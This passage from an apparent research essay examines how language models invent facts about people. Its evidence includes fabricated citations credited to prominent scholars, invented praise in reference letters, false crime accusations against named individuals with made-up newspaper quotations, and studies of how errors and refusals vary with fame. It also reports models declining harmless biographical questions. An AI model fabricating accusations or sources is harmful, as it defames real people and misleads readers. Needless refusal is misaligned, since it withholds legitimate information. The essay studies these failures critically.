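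Some of the prominence could come from accidental matches. A common name made up by a model may happen to belong to a real researcher, and researchers who have published a lot on a subject are more likely to be matched this way. Zhao and colleagues accepted a match only when the citing paper was close in subject to the researcher's own work, which excludes namesakes in other fields but not prolific ones in the same field.

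The preference for prominent scholars also appears in references to real papers, where such accidents matter less. In the papers that contain invented references, the real ones lean towards productive and highly cited authors. Naser found something similar when he asked models for references directly. The real papers they named had median citation counts of about 360 to 1,130, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the fields.

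Favouring prominent scholars is different from flattering the person a text is about, because a model can do it without any tendency to praise. When ChatGPT gave Zuckerman a Harvard master's degree, it improved the record of someone the user had asked about. A user who asks for papers on novice programmers, by contrast, has not asked about Luxton-Reilly. His name is likely to appear next to that subject, and a model that picks likely names will keep choosing people who already appear in many reference lists.

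A falsely credited paper may make a scholar look better by adding to their citation count, but it can also credit them with a finding they never made and would dispute. It more clearly harms the people who did the relevant work, such as the three scholars who actually wrote "Conversing with Copilot."

The pattern also limits what we can learn from citations about moderately known people. When a user requests a biography of a little-known professor, the model has to write about that person or decline, but when a user requests references, the model chooses the names and is unlikely to pick a researcher whose name it has barely learned. Within a field, more prominent researchers are therefore probably more likely to be credited with papers that don't exist. But a scholar with 68.8 percent more publications than the average cited author can still be almost unknown outside the field, and may be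 the sort of person whose doctorate a model gets wrong.

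## Reference letters and crime reports: when inventions flatter and when they accuse

Reference letters are meant to praise people, and crime reports are meant to describe what people did wrong. Comparing the two can help show whether models flatter people or only follow the genre. A tendency to flatter would have to go beyond what the genre explains, for example through praise the genre doesn't call for, or fewer invented offences than imitating real crime reports would produce.

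### Praise in reference letters

*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) compares the letters that models write for men and women. It also tests whether the sentences a model invents are more positive than the letter as a whole.

They took biographies from Wikipedia, changed the names and made a male and a female version of each. They asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model, to write reference letters from these biographies, and kept 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca. They then split each letter into sentences and used one program to check whether each sentence followed from the biography, counting any that did not as a hallucination. They used another program to pick out the positive sentences, and compared the share of positive sentences among the hallucinations with the share in the full letters.

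| Model | Subjects | What the test looked for | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | men | inventions more positive than the full letter | 8.28 × 10⁻⁹ |
| ChatGPT | women | inventions less positive than the full letter | 1.00 |
| Alpaca | men | inventions more positive than the full letter | 6.05 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Alpaca | women | inventions less positive than the full letter | 0.99 |

If the details ChatGPT invented about men were no more positive than the letters containing them, a difference this large would occur by chance about eight times in a billion.

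The inventions were more positive for women too, though the results are easy to misread as showing no difference. Wan and colleagues were looking for harm to women, so they tested only whether the inventions about women were less positive. A p-value near 1 in such a test means that the difference was in the opposite direction. A test of whether the inventions were more positive would have given 1 minus the printed value, which is at most about 0.005 for ChatGPT and about 0.01 for Alpaca. ChatGPT's letters for men were more positive overall than its letters for women (p = 1.58 × 10⁻⁹), but these tests can't show whether the inventions widened that gap.

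A p-value does not measure the size of a difference, and with thousands of letters even a small difference would be statistically significant. Comparing the inventions with letters that include them also makes any difference look smaller than it is.

A bigger problem is that the test counted ordinary praise as invention. One letter said that a comedian's "infectious personality and positive attitude make her a joy to work with." No Wikipedia biography would imply that, and nobody could check it. The sentences that did follow from the biography presumably restated jobs and works, which are mostly neutral. So the test largely found that the praise in a reference letter is more positive than the facts, which is probably also true of letters by human referees.

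Some of the inventions were closer to false facts than to compliments. One letter said that a man's reputation had led him to represent many organisations. In a smaller experiment, ChatGPT received only a few details about Joseph, such as that he was a 22-year-old student at UCLA, and it credited him with community service and membership of engineering clubs. Wan and colleagues did not score such claims separately from general compliments, so their result doesn't show how often a model adds something like a false degree or award.

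### Fictional people with few troubles

Describing an ordinary person doesn't require praise. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, had six open models write roughly a million profiles of fictional Americans for simulated opinion surveys. Each profile started with an age, sex, race and state drawn from census data. In one version, the model added facts such as education and occupation from fixed lists. In another, it also added opinions and hobbies in its own words, and in the most detailed version it wrote a free description. The researchers instructed the models to create realistic and diverse people.

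The profiles became more positive as the models supplied more of the detail. In the free descriptions, words such as "love," "proud," "family" and "community" were common, and terms for hardship or bad experiences were absent.

The format could account for part of the trend. Li and colleagues measured tone with TextBlob, a program that scores text largely by looking up words in a list. A form that says "Employed" and "Bachelor's" gives it almost nothing to score, unlike a paragraph of prose. The format doesn't explain the missing hardships as easily, but that finding comes from a picture of the most frequent words in profiles from Florida. If one profile in ten mentioned a divorce, an illness or a debt, each in different words, none of those words might be frequent enough to appear.

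These profiles can't be false because the people don't exist, but they suggest what a model writes when it has only a few facts and must make up the rest. If it fills gaps about a real person in the same way, the result will tend to be rosier than the person's life, as when ChatGPT gave Zuckerman's single friends a spouse and two children.

Errors about real people show a weaker pattern. Flattering details were a minority of both the false values Monperrus printed and the contradicted scenes in Renze's memoir.

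### How a false accusation gets its details

In March 2025, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. The complaint (noyb, 2025) reproduces ChatGPT's answer, which said that Holmen had murdered two of his sons and tried to murder the third. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime, but he does come from Trondheim, the town in the story, and has three sons.

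Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, exposed bribery at Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. He was the company's chief financial officer in 2005 when he discovered that it was bribing foreign officials. He told The Courier that ChatGPT's answers ran to five or six paragraphs, some entirely correct, but then said he had gone to jail for the bribery.

The American law professor Jonathan Turley learned of a false accusation from a colleague, Eugene Volokh, who had asked ChatGPT about sexual harassment at law schools. Turley (2023), in *Defamed by ChatGPT*, reprints the request and the answer. Volokh also asked ChatGPT about a man he calls R.R., whom he and a co-author had publicly accused of arranging fraudulent court orders to hide criticism of his clients. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* reproduces that conversation. The four false reports fill many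 of the same slots:

| Slot | Holmen | Hood | Turley | R.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | murder and attempted murder of his sons | bribery | harassment of a former student | wire fraud |
| Date | December 2020 | that of the real scandal | 2018 | plea in 2019, later changed to 2018 |
| Place | a pond near his home in Trondheim | not reported | a class trip to Alaska | a federal court in Arizona |
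| Outcome | 21 years in prison | 30 months in jail | a complaint | guilty plea, probation and a $50,000 fine |
| Press | "widely covered in the media" | not reported | a quotation from the *Washington Post* | quotations from the *Guardian*, Reuters and the *Washington Post* |
| True parts | home town, three sons | employer, names and dates | he is a law professor | Volokh's public accusation |

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) observe in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that models give false crime reports the details a real one would contain, including quotations from reputable newspapers. The quoted articles don't exist. ChatGPT's false story about Holmen also gives the boys' ages and describes the local community's shock. It includes a 21-year sentence, which ChatGPT called the maximum in Norway and which a reader would expect for a double murder there.

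In the conversation about R.R., ChatGPT added invented details one step at a time. It first described the real accusation fairly well, then added a guilty plea, three years of probation and a fine of no stated size. When Volokh asked for more, it set the fine at $50,000 and said that R.R. had agreed to cooperate with investigators. When he asked for its source, it moved the plea back a year and added a charge of identity theft. Asked for quotations, it gave three, dated 5 and 6 December 2018, and when he asked for a longer one, it added a date for the sentencing hearing. As with Hanff's supposed death, the user was asking each time for another standard detail of a story already in the conversation. ChatGPT did leave a few details out, saying that it couldn't provide a case number or find a press release from the Justice Department.

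### What the questions asked for

Volokh asked ChatGPT for at least five examples of harassment at law schools, with quotations from newspapers, so it had to name professors and describe what they had done. Its answer apparently included false accusations against two professors besides Turley. Turley suggests that political bias might cause such errors, though he allows that his own case might not be an example. The request explains the accusation without any such bias, because a model asked to name a law professor is likely to pick one who is often in the news, much as models credit invented papers to prominent scholars.

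In a later comment under Turley's post, someone reports asking ChatGPT to explain the harassment claims against him and getting a different story, in which a former paralegal had sued him in August 2021. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but we would expect two incompatible accounts if the model had not learned of any accusation and was inventing one to fit each question.

GPT-4, the newer model at the time, made the same kind of error. Volokh asked it for newspaper articles about at least six real crimes by real law professors. It listed six, of which at least four seemed to be invented. One entry described a former dean's ten-month sentence for tax fraud and included a disapproving quotation from a prosecutor.

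According to UTS (2024), a publication of the University of Technology Sydney, Hood's case also began with a question about his role in the bribery scandal. In all these cases, the user had already set the genre by asking about an offence or an accusation, so we can learn as little about a model's general tendencies from the results as from the praise in reference letters.

Holmen's question was different because it asked only who he was. If ChatGPT had no other context, his case is strong evidence against a general tendency to flatter. But The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that journalists could not reproduce the answer and that the full chat history is not public. Earlier messages might have mentioned his family, which would explain how ChatGPT got the number and sex of his children right. Volokh had the same problem with R.R. He first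 reported that the name alone was enough to produce a claim that R.R. had pleaded guilty, but a colleague who tried it got no such claim. Volokh withdrew the report because his previous questions might have influenced the answer.

Holmen is also not a moderately known person. The complaint describes him as a "regular person" who has never held public office or attracted public attention, so his case can't support the claim that errors are most common for moderately known people. It counts against part of the proposed explanation, that a model tends to decline to answer when it has almost no information about someone.

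### The wrong role in a real crime

Hood's case suggests a cause besides genre. Pages about the bribery scandal mention his name alongside charges, guilty pleas and penalties, so a model could learn to associate him with them without learning that he was the whistleblower.

Other cases fit this explanation. Henderson and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 generated a claim that a court had found one of them, Mark Lemley, liable for misappropriating trade secrets, a subject he has written academic articles about. Jimmy Keene, a former prisoner who helped the FBI and inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google. He alleges that its AI described him as a convicted murderer serving a life sentence, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*.

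If this explanation is right, false accusations should be more common against people who write about, investigate or report crime than against people equally well known for something else. A researcher could check this by asking a model about matched groups, such as criminal lawyers and tax lawyers. This would also help distinguish mistaken roles from genre defaults, since a default offence should appear about equally often in both groups.

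### Outcomes by late 2026

None of the three best-known complaints has led to a ruling. Holmen's was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing, according to noyb's case page. The Irish data protection authority now leads the case, and the page's last entry is from June 2025. Hood gave up his planned lawsuit in early 2024, mainly because of the cost. By then, OpenAI had corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message when asked about him, which reduced the damages he could expect. Willison (2024) says in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that Hood settled out of court, but this conflicts with Hood's own account. Turley had not sued by late 2024, and he told 404 Media (*Not Just 'David Mayer'*) that OpenAI had never contacted him.

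Lawsuits by other people have had mixed results. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it said that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Cleary Gottlieb's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT Output* (2025) notes that Walters was never a party to the case. He sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. According to yam News's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), the court ruled against him because the journalist had not believed the claim and Walters had proved neither negligence nor harm. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck settled with Meta in August 2025 over similar claims. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge let his suit against Google go ahead in July 2026, without deciding whether Google is liable. Cai argues in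 *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* that courts in China, Germany and the United States increasingly hold AI companies responsible for managing such errors.

### Why false prizes can outnumber lost ones

Even a model with no preference for flattery can produce mostly flattering errors. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 scholars hold a certain prize, and that a model gets prize status wrong for 5 percent of those who have it and 5 percent of those who don't. Then

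$$990 \times 0.05 = 49.5 \quad\text{gain a false prize, and}\quad 10 \times 0.05 = 0.5 \quad\text{lose a real one.}$$

About 99 percent of the errors are flattering because 99 times as many people could gain the prize as could lose it. The ratio would be the same whether the error rate were 1 percent or 20 percent.

This is a useful warning against reading a preference into a lopsided count, but it depends on the two error rates being equal, which they need not be for a model that guesses at random. Suppose a model has learned that 1 percent of scholars hold the prize, but not which ones, and assigns prizes at random at that rate. On average, it will give 9.9 people a false prize and miss 9.9 real ones, so the two error counts are equal. The table adds a third model, which also guesses but has learned mostly from published biographies, where I assume 6 percent of the subjects hold the prize.

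| Model | False prizes | Missed prizes | Prizes awarded in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about 5 percent of each group | 49.5 | 0.5 | 59 |
| Guesses at the true rate of 1 percent | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Guesses at a rate of 6 percent | 59.4 | 9.4 | 60 |

In each row, false prizes minus missed prizes equals the total awarded minus the 10 that scholars really hold. This is always true because correctly reported prizes count in both totals and cancel out. Flattering errors therefore outnumber unflattering ones only when a model awards more prizes than exist. The 5 percent model awards nearly six times as many as it should. A model can do this without any wish to please, but the arithmetic doesn't explain why it would. One possible reason is that it learned from biographies of unusually successful people.

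In practice, the imbalance in reported errors should be even larger, because a checker who counts false atomic facts won't count a real prize that the biography leaves out.

The same arithmetic applies to anything rare, including a criminal conviction. If 10 of the 1,000 scholars had convictions and the model got 5 percent of each group wrong, it would falsely accuse about 50 people and wrongly clear fewer than one. Rarity alone therefore can't make errors flattering. Whether they flatter also depends on which rare facts a text normally includes, and a professional biography usually lists prizes but not convictions.

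The result reverses for good things that most people in a group have, because errors that favor neither direction would then mostly make people look worse. Among 1,000 professors of whom 950 have a doctorate, the same 5 percent error rate would take the degree away from 47.5 and give it to 2.5 who lack one.

### Who notices and who complains

The published cases can't show how many inventions flatter and how many accuse. Suppose chatbots invent 1,000 prizes and 50 crimes. If one in a hundred of the people credited with prizes and half of those accused of crimes publicly report the error, the published cases will include 10 prizes and 25 crimes, even though chatbots invented 20 times as many prizes as crimes.

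Defamation law adds to this imbalance because nobody can sue over a flattering invention such as a MacArthur fellowship. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts nine US lawsuits over allegedly defamatory AI output by June 2026, though not all involve outright invention. In the two newest, Sergii Grybniak complains that AI systems from Google and X said a court had found he committed fraud. The US financial regulator had accused him of fraud, but the court ruled only that he had failed to register an offering. The systems seem to have presented the allegation as a court finding, just as ChatGPT presented newspapers that had quoted Bernoff as newspapers he wrote for.

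Accused people may also fail to notice. Turley found out only because Volokh emailed him. The models accused the other law professors in response to someone else's question, and Volokh removed the professors' names from GPT-4's answers before publishing them. People who look themselves up will usually ask for a biography, so they are more likely to see a false award than a false crime that appears only when a stranger asks about scandals.

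AI companies can also remove the accusations that people complain about. In late 2024, the ChatGPT app ended the conversation with an error if a user mentioned Turley or any of several other people, including Hood. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, describes this as being defamed and then deleted. Willison notes that OpenAI's programming interface was unaffected, so a researcher who used it could still have found errors that users of the app no longer saw. ChatGPT stopped repeating the murder story about Holmen once it began searching the web for information about people, according to noyb's press release. OpenAI responded to the group's earlier complaint, about a public figure's wrong date of birth, by saying that it could block such information but not correct it.

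Safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful answers, might suppress accusations more widely. GPT-3.5 accused Lemley and GPT-4 did not, and Volokh found that GPT-4 also did not repeat R.R.'s guilty plea. But the two models differ in many ways, and GPT-4 still invented crimes by law professors when asked for them. If safety training does suppress accusations, a larger share of the remaining errors will be flattering, even if the model invents no more prizes than before.

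### Three explanations compared

Positive source texts, errors about rare things, and training to please could each fill a biography with false prizes. The last of these refers to the stage of training in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. If raters prefer flattering answers, the model may learn to flatter. The three explanations make different predictions about other cases:

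| Case | Positive source texts | Equal error rates | Training to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare prize in a biography | often added | often added | often added |
| An offence in a crime report | often added | often added | added less often than imitation would predict |
| A professor's doctorate | rarely removed | sometimes removed | rarely removed |
| The same model before training on ratings | similar errors | similar errors | fewer flattering errors |
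| A user who says they are the subject | no change | no change | more flattering errors |

The source-text explanation has to include texts that are not positive, such as crime reports and memoirs of hardship. It then accounts for more of the evidence than the other explanations do, from the awards ChatGPT invented for Zuckerman's friends to the convictions invented in response to Volokh's questions. It doesn't explain the answer Holmen received unless something earlier in the conversation, or something associated with his name, suggested a crime.

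Equal error rates fit the false prizes better than they fit the errors about doctorates. Models sometimes gave a doctorate to Zuckerman, who had none, but none of the errors that Monperrus printed took his away. If models erred equally in both directions, they should occasionally have taken away a professor's real doctorate. This is only suggestive, because it rests on one professor and an incomplete list of errors.

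Training to please is the hardest explanation to judge, because most of the evidence comes from genres that already call for praise. It could explain why the fictional Americans have so few troubles, but a model could also have learned that from cheerful profiles on the web. Models still invent damaging details when a question calls for them, so any tendency to flatter is too weak to prevent this. The training may still have reduced the number of accusations, since nobody knows how many the same models would have made without it.

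Li and colleagues have released their million profiles, which would allow a partial test of whether training on human preferences makes profiles more cheerful. Two of their six models are Llama 3.1 70B and Nemotron 70B, which Nvidia made by training Llama further on human preferences. If Nemotron's profiles are clearly more cheerful than Llama's when both start from the same census details, the extra training is a likely cause. Similar profiles would not rule out preference training as a cause, because Llama had already received some.

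## How error rates change as people become better known

Most of the people in these cases came to notice because a model had written something false about them, so their fame is weak evidence of who is most at risk. Since 2022, researchers have tested this by asking a model the same questions about many people, from the obscure to the famous, and counting the errors at each level of fame. They mostly find that answers become more accurate as people become better known, so error rates are highest for the least-known people, not the moderately known. But the result can change when the model is allowed to decline to answer and researchers count false answers as a share of all questions asked.

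### The first long-tail studies

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measures how models' accuracy on standard sets of factual questions varies with the number of relevant documents in their training text. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as a poet and the town where she was born. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000. When the researchers retrained a smaller model without some of these documents, its accuracy on the affected questions fell, which suggests that the documents themselves raise accuracy.

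In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known a subject is. Their dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on facts such as a person's occupation or birthplace. Models answered more accurately when the subject had more page views, and larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on well-known subjects.

*Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports an even better predictor of accuracy than popularity, namely how often the subject and the answer appear together.

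Min and colleagues found the same trend in whole biographies. Every model they tested scored lower the less known the person was. Even PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored about half as well on the least-known people as on the best-known.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes a test in which models had to choose between two scientists. When the models were given only the names, every combination of model and reasoning level made fewer errors if at least one of the two was among the most famous 1 percent. The error rate fell from 10.9 to 5.1 percent for a GPT model with its reasoning set to high, and from 38.4 to 27.8 percent for DeepSeek with its reasoning set to low.

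None of these results shows what share of questions a model answers falsely when it is allowed to decline. The scientist test required the model to choose an answer, and FActScore leaves refusals out. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary accuracy score counts a refusal and a false answer as the same failure.

### How declining moves the peak

The computer scientist Daniel Russell saw both behaviours when he asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard for a 500-word biography of himself. ChatGPT wrote one that he judged to be about 50 percent correct. Bard replied that it did not have enough information about him, although the first 26 Google results for his name and profession were about him. Badhe and colleagues write that training on human feedback can lead a model to refuse obscure but harmless questions, which may explain Bard's reply.

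The number of false answers per question depends on two things:

$$F = a \times w,$$

where $a$ is the share of questions that the model answers and $w$ is the share of those answers that are wrong. As people become better known, $a$ usually rises and $w$ usually falls, so $F$ can go either way. The figures in this table are invented to show how a peak can arise:

| | Famous people | People of middling fame | Unknown people |
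|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| Answers that are wrong | 3% | 40% | 95% |
| False answers per 100 questions | 3 | 36 | 10 |
| False answers per 100 if the model must always answer | 3 | 40 | 95 |

The model answers nine times as many questions about moderately known people as about unknown people. The share of its answers that are wrong falls by more than half, but the number of wrong answers still nearly quadruples. That number falls for famous people, because the model is more accurate about them and already answers most questions about moderately known people.

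With these error rates, false answers would peak among moderately known people only if the model declined at least 62 percent of questions about unknown people. If it declined only half, unknown people would still receive the most false answers, about 48 per 100 questions.

Suppose a model writes a 30-claim biography of anyone about whom it has learned at least five facts, inventing the rest, and declines to write about everyone else. If it has learned 25 facts about someone, the biography contains five false claims. If it has learned five, the biography contains 25 false claims, and if it has learned only four, there are no errors because it declines. Errors therefore peak among the least-known people the model will write about. If its developer makes it more cautious, the peak moves to better-known people, so two models can peak at different numbers of page views.

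### GPT-4 and Llama 2 on the same questions

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured both parts of the formula. They gave 16 models about 18,000 short questions on films, books, academic research and general subjects. They told the models to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence and showed them an example of such a reply.

The researchers ranked the subjects by popularity, using measures such as votes or the number of recorded facts, and split them into three groups with equal shares of the total popularity. The top group is small because its members are so popular, and the bottom group contains the great majority of subjects. Each group supplied the same number of questions. For each model, the first three rows show how it handled all the questions, and the fourth shows its error rate on those it answered.

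| Model and result | Top group | Middle group | Bottom group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: correct | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4: wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4: declined | 36.4% | 46.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4: wrong when it answered | 37% | 37% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B: correct | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 70B: wrong | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 70B: declined | 53.5% | 53.8% | 55.3% |
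| Llama 2 70B: wrong when it answered | 65% | 71% | 86% |

When they answered, both models were least reliable about the least-known subjects. But GPT-4 declined far more of those questions, so it gave fewer false answers about the least-known subjects than about the best-known. Llama 2 declined just over half the questions in every group, apparently largely regardless of how well known the subject was, and its false answers became more common as subjects became more obscure. Declining reduces false answers only when a model declines questions it would otherwise get wrong.

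Neither model's false answers peak in the middle group. GPT-4's false answers peak in the top group, which the claim about middling fame doesn't predict. However, the top group includes many people who are only moderately known, so a peak among them could be hidden within it. In the film database, the top group has 34,903 of more than seven million people, so a character actor ranked 30,000th is grouped with the biggest stars. In the computer science publication database, the top group has 79,521 scholars.

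There is a faint sign that errors peak at middling popularity. GPT-4 was wrong on 21.4 percent of the most popular tenth of questions in the top group, slightly less than the 23.3 percent for the whole group. On film questions alone, its rate of false answers was highest in the middle group, at 16.9 percent, compared with 14.8 percent in the top group and 14.7 percent in the bottom group. But the top tenth had only about 600 questions, and each film group had about 1,000, so chance could easily explain differences of two percentage points.

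Some of GPT-4's errors resemble those in the false biographies. When asked where Josef Kittler, an expert on pattern recognition, took his doctorate, it gave the University of Surrey, where he became a professor, instead of Cambridge. It also labeled Tj Singh, who worked on visual effects for the film *John Carter*, an actor, which is the most obvious guess for someone in a film database.

### Parents, spouses and birth dates

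Kittler's false doctorate is based on his real connection to Surrey, while "actor" could be a guess about anyone who has worked on a film. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how common each kind of error is at different levels of fame. They asked LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, which are common details in a biography. The model had to complete sentences such as "The name of the spouse of [subject] is," so it had little opportunity to decline.

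For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked the model from using the person's name as it predicted the answer. If this changed the prediction more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error "associated," because it depended on something the model had learned about that name. They called the other errors "unassociated." Placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, where he lived and worked, would be a typical associated error. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since an error just below it may also depend partly on the name.

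Cheang and colleagues then divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. They report the results for the lowest and highest groups as percentages, and their totals for all 12,293 questions allow an estimate for the middle group if the three were equally large:

| Result | Lowest group | Middle group (estimate) | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 29% | 52% |
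| Associated error | 1% | 19% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 52% | 34% |
| All errors | 95% | 71% | 48% |

The total error rate falls steadily with fame, as in the earlier studies. Associated errors, however, are most common in the middle group on this estimate. They are almost absent for the least-known people, because the model has learned too little about them to make such errors. The middle group has the highest rate even if the groups are unequal in size, as long as the least-known group contains more than about a fifth of the questions.

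Associated errors are harder to remove than unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82 percent of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28 percent of those that had produced associated ones. It also refused 29.5 percent of the questions it had previously got right.

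Applying these refusal rates to the table gives a rough idea of which errors would remain. In the lowest group, the model would still make 18 percent of the unassociated errors and 72 percent of the associated ones:

$$94 \times 0.18 + 1 \times 0.72 \approx 18 \text{ false answers per 100 questions.}$$

The same calculation gives about 23 for the middle group and 16 for the highest. Before refusal training, the figures were 95, 71 and 48, from the lowest group to the highest. The training would thus turn a steady decline into a modest peak in the middle group.

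This peak does not depend on the guess about group sizes. About 19 false answers per 100 would remain across all the questions, and the lowest and highest groups are both below that average, so the middle group must be above it. But the calculation assumes that the refusal rates for each kind of error are the same at every level of fame, which Cheang and colleagues did not test. If the model refused questions about famous people less often, the highest group could have the most false answers, as it did for GPT-4.

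Of these measurements, this result comes closest to supporting the claim about middling fame, and it concerns real people and biographical facts. It also suggests a slightly different reason for the peak, which is that a model has learned enough about people of middling fame to make a wrong answer look, internally, like a right one. However, the model used here is small, and companies use more elaborate methods to train their chatbots to decline to answer.

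### From short answers to whole biographies

*WILDHALLUCINATIONS* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested longer answers on subjects that people had asked a chatbot about. The researchers extracted 7,919 names of people, places, products and other things from a collection of a million conversations. About half of these had no Wikipedia page. The researchers asked 15 models for a paragraph on each, then used Min and colleagues' method to check the 118,785 texts against web pages.

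Thirteen of the 15 models scored lower on people than on the other four of the five largest categories, which were culture, geography, computing and finance. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 80 percent on people and at least 89 percent on each of the others. The two exceptions, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, were also the models that declined to answer most often.

Haiku had the best overall score, 93.4 percent, but responded to only 73 percent of the requests. GPT-4o scored 92.3 percent and responded to 95 percent. The researchers also compared five leading models on the 5,891 subjects that all of them had written about. GPT-4o came first with 95.1 percent, ahead of Haiku with 93.7 percent. Haiku had led the full ranking because it declined to write about many of the harder subjects.

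The researchers conclude that models hallucinate more about subjects without Wikipedia pages and, when they cannot search, about rarer ones. But both comparisons use a score that gives a text one point if every fact is correct and none otherwise, including when the model refuses to answer. A model that declined every obscure name would score the same as one that invented everything, so the lower scores don't show that false claims became more common, or at what level of fame they peak.

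The measure of rarity is also a weak guide to fame. It is based on the probability that Llama 3 8B assigns to a name appearing on its own, which can be low for an unusual name even if its owner is fairly well known. The researchers also removed names with several meanings, which probably excluded many people with namesakes, who are at particular risk of mixed-up biographies. They excluded the most obscure people too, by removing names for which they found no usable web page.

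Larger models may write more false facts even as they learn more true ones. For *From Loops to Oops* (2024), Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues had Pythia models of several sizes, all trained on the same text, write biographies of 25 people at each of five levels of fame. For the least-known people, larger models wrote more facts in total and more false ones, while smaller models repeated themselves more often. They report similar trends at the other four levels. The share of false facts need not rise as well, and Ivgi and colleagues note that Min and colleagues found larger models within a family to be more precise.

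Within a single answer, errors tend to come late. Ivgi and colleagues also asked models to list 25 items when fewer correct ones existed, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. The models usually gave correct items first, then false ones, and finally repeated earlier items. If biographies follow a similar order, a request for 500 words about someone with a thin record should produce a sound opening and an unreliable second half, though a two-sentence biography of the same person might be correct.

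### Names that belong to nobody

The explanation for a peak at middling fame assumes that models decline when they know nothing about a name. Researchers can test this with names that don't exist, because any description of them must be false. Bang and colleagues did so with invented animals, plants, bacteria, medicines, businesses, events and products. In a separate test, they asked short questions about real subjects with Wikipedia pages. The results for five of their 13 models show how widely refusal varies:

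| Model | Real subjects: answered | Real subjects: answers that were wrong | False answers per 100 questions | Invented names accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 48% | 8 | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43% | 27% | 12 | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36% | 51% | 19 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 45% | 43 | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 81% | 75 | 86% |

Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o were wrong about equally often when they answered. But GPT-4o hardly ever declined to answer, so it gave about five times as many false answers per question and about six times as many correct ones. Declining more often usually reduces correct answers as well as false ones.

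Bang and colleagues sorted the real subjects into ten levels according to how central their pages are in Wikipedia's network of links. Models generally declined more questions about the less central subjects and were wrong more often when they did answer. GPT-4o declined few questions at any level, so it should give the most false answers about the least central subjects. For Llama 3.1 405B, the share of its answers that were wrong stayed fairly constant as subjects became more central, while refusals fell. If that share were exactly constant, the model would give the most false answers about the best-known subjects, because it answers more questions about them. False answers can therefore be most numerous for the least-known or the best-known subjects, depending on the model, even when the questions are the same.

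*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested newer models with a larger set of 62,411 invented terms and names, made by recombining parts of real ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated invented events, places and works as real in 9 percent of cases when asked whether they existed, but in 31 percent when asked what the name referred to. A request for a biography also assumes the person exists, so it too may make models less likely to refuse.

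Newer models do not consistently decline to answer more often. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the previous version, gave a false description in only 19 percent of cases when asked what an invented name referred to. Qiu and colleagues found that stronger models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were generally more likely to answer "uncertain" about invented subjects. However, their test asked models to judge finished texts, and a model that answers "uncertain" about such a text may still write one when asked.

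Jung and Gonen also compared refusal rates for invented and real names across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject type. The rates for invented names correlated strongly with those for rare real names (0.78) and only weakly with those for common ones (0.31). A model that declines invented names therefore tends to decline rare real ones too, which must be true if the middling-fame explanation is right. But the rare names appeared no more than 15 times in a large body of web text and the common ones at least 500 times, so the comparison left out the names in between, where errors should peak.

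Refusals can also contain invented details. Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses in which models had declined to describe an invented subject, and 11 contained false information about something related. In one, a model said it knew of no "Delta Air train crash" but then described a false incident involving the airline. The formula counts these responses as refusals, so it understates the number of false claims.

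Neither set of invented names includes people's names. Jung and Gonen left them out to avoid privacy problems, and Bang and colleagues chose other kinds of subject. The results may well be different for people. An unfamiliar medicine might not exist, but nearly any plausible combination of first name and surname belongs to somebody, so an unfamiliar name gives a model less evidence that the person is invented.

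### When the model can search

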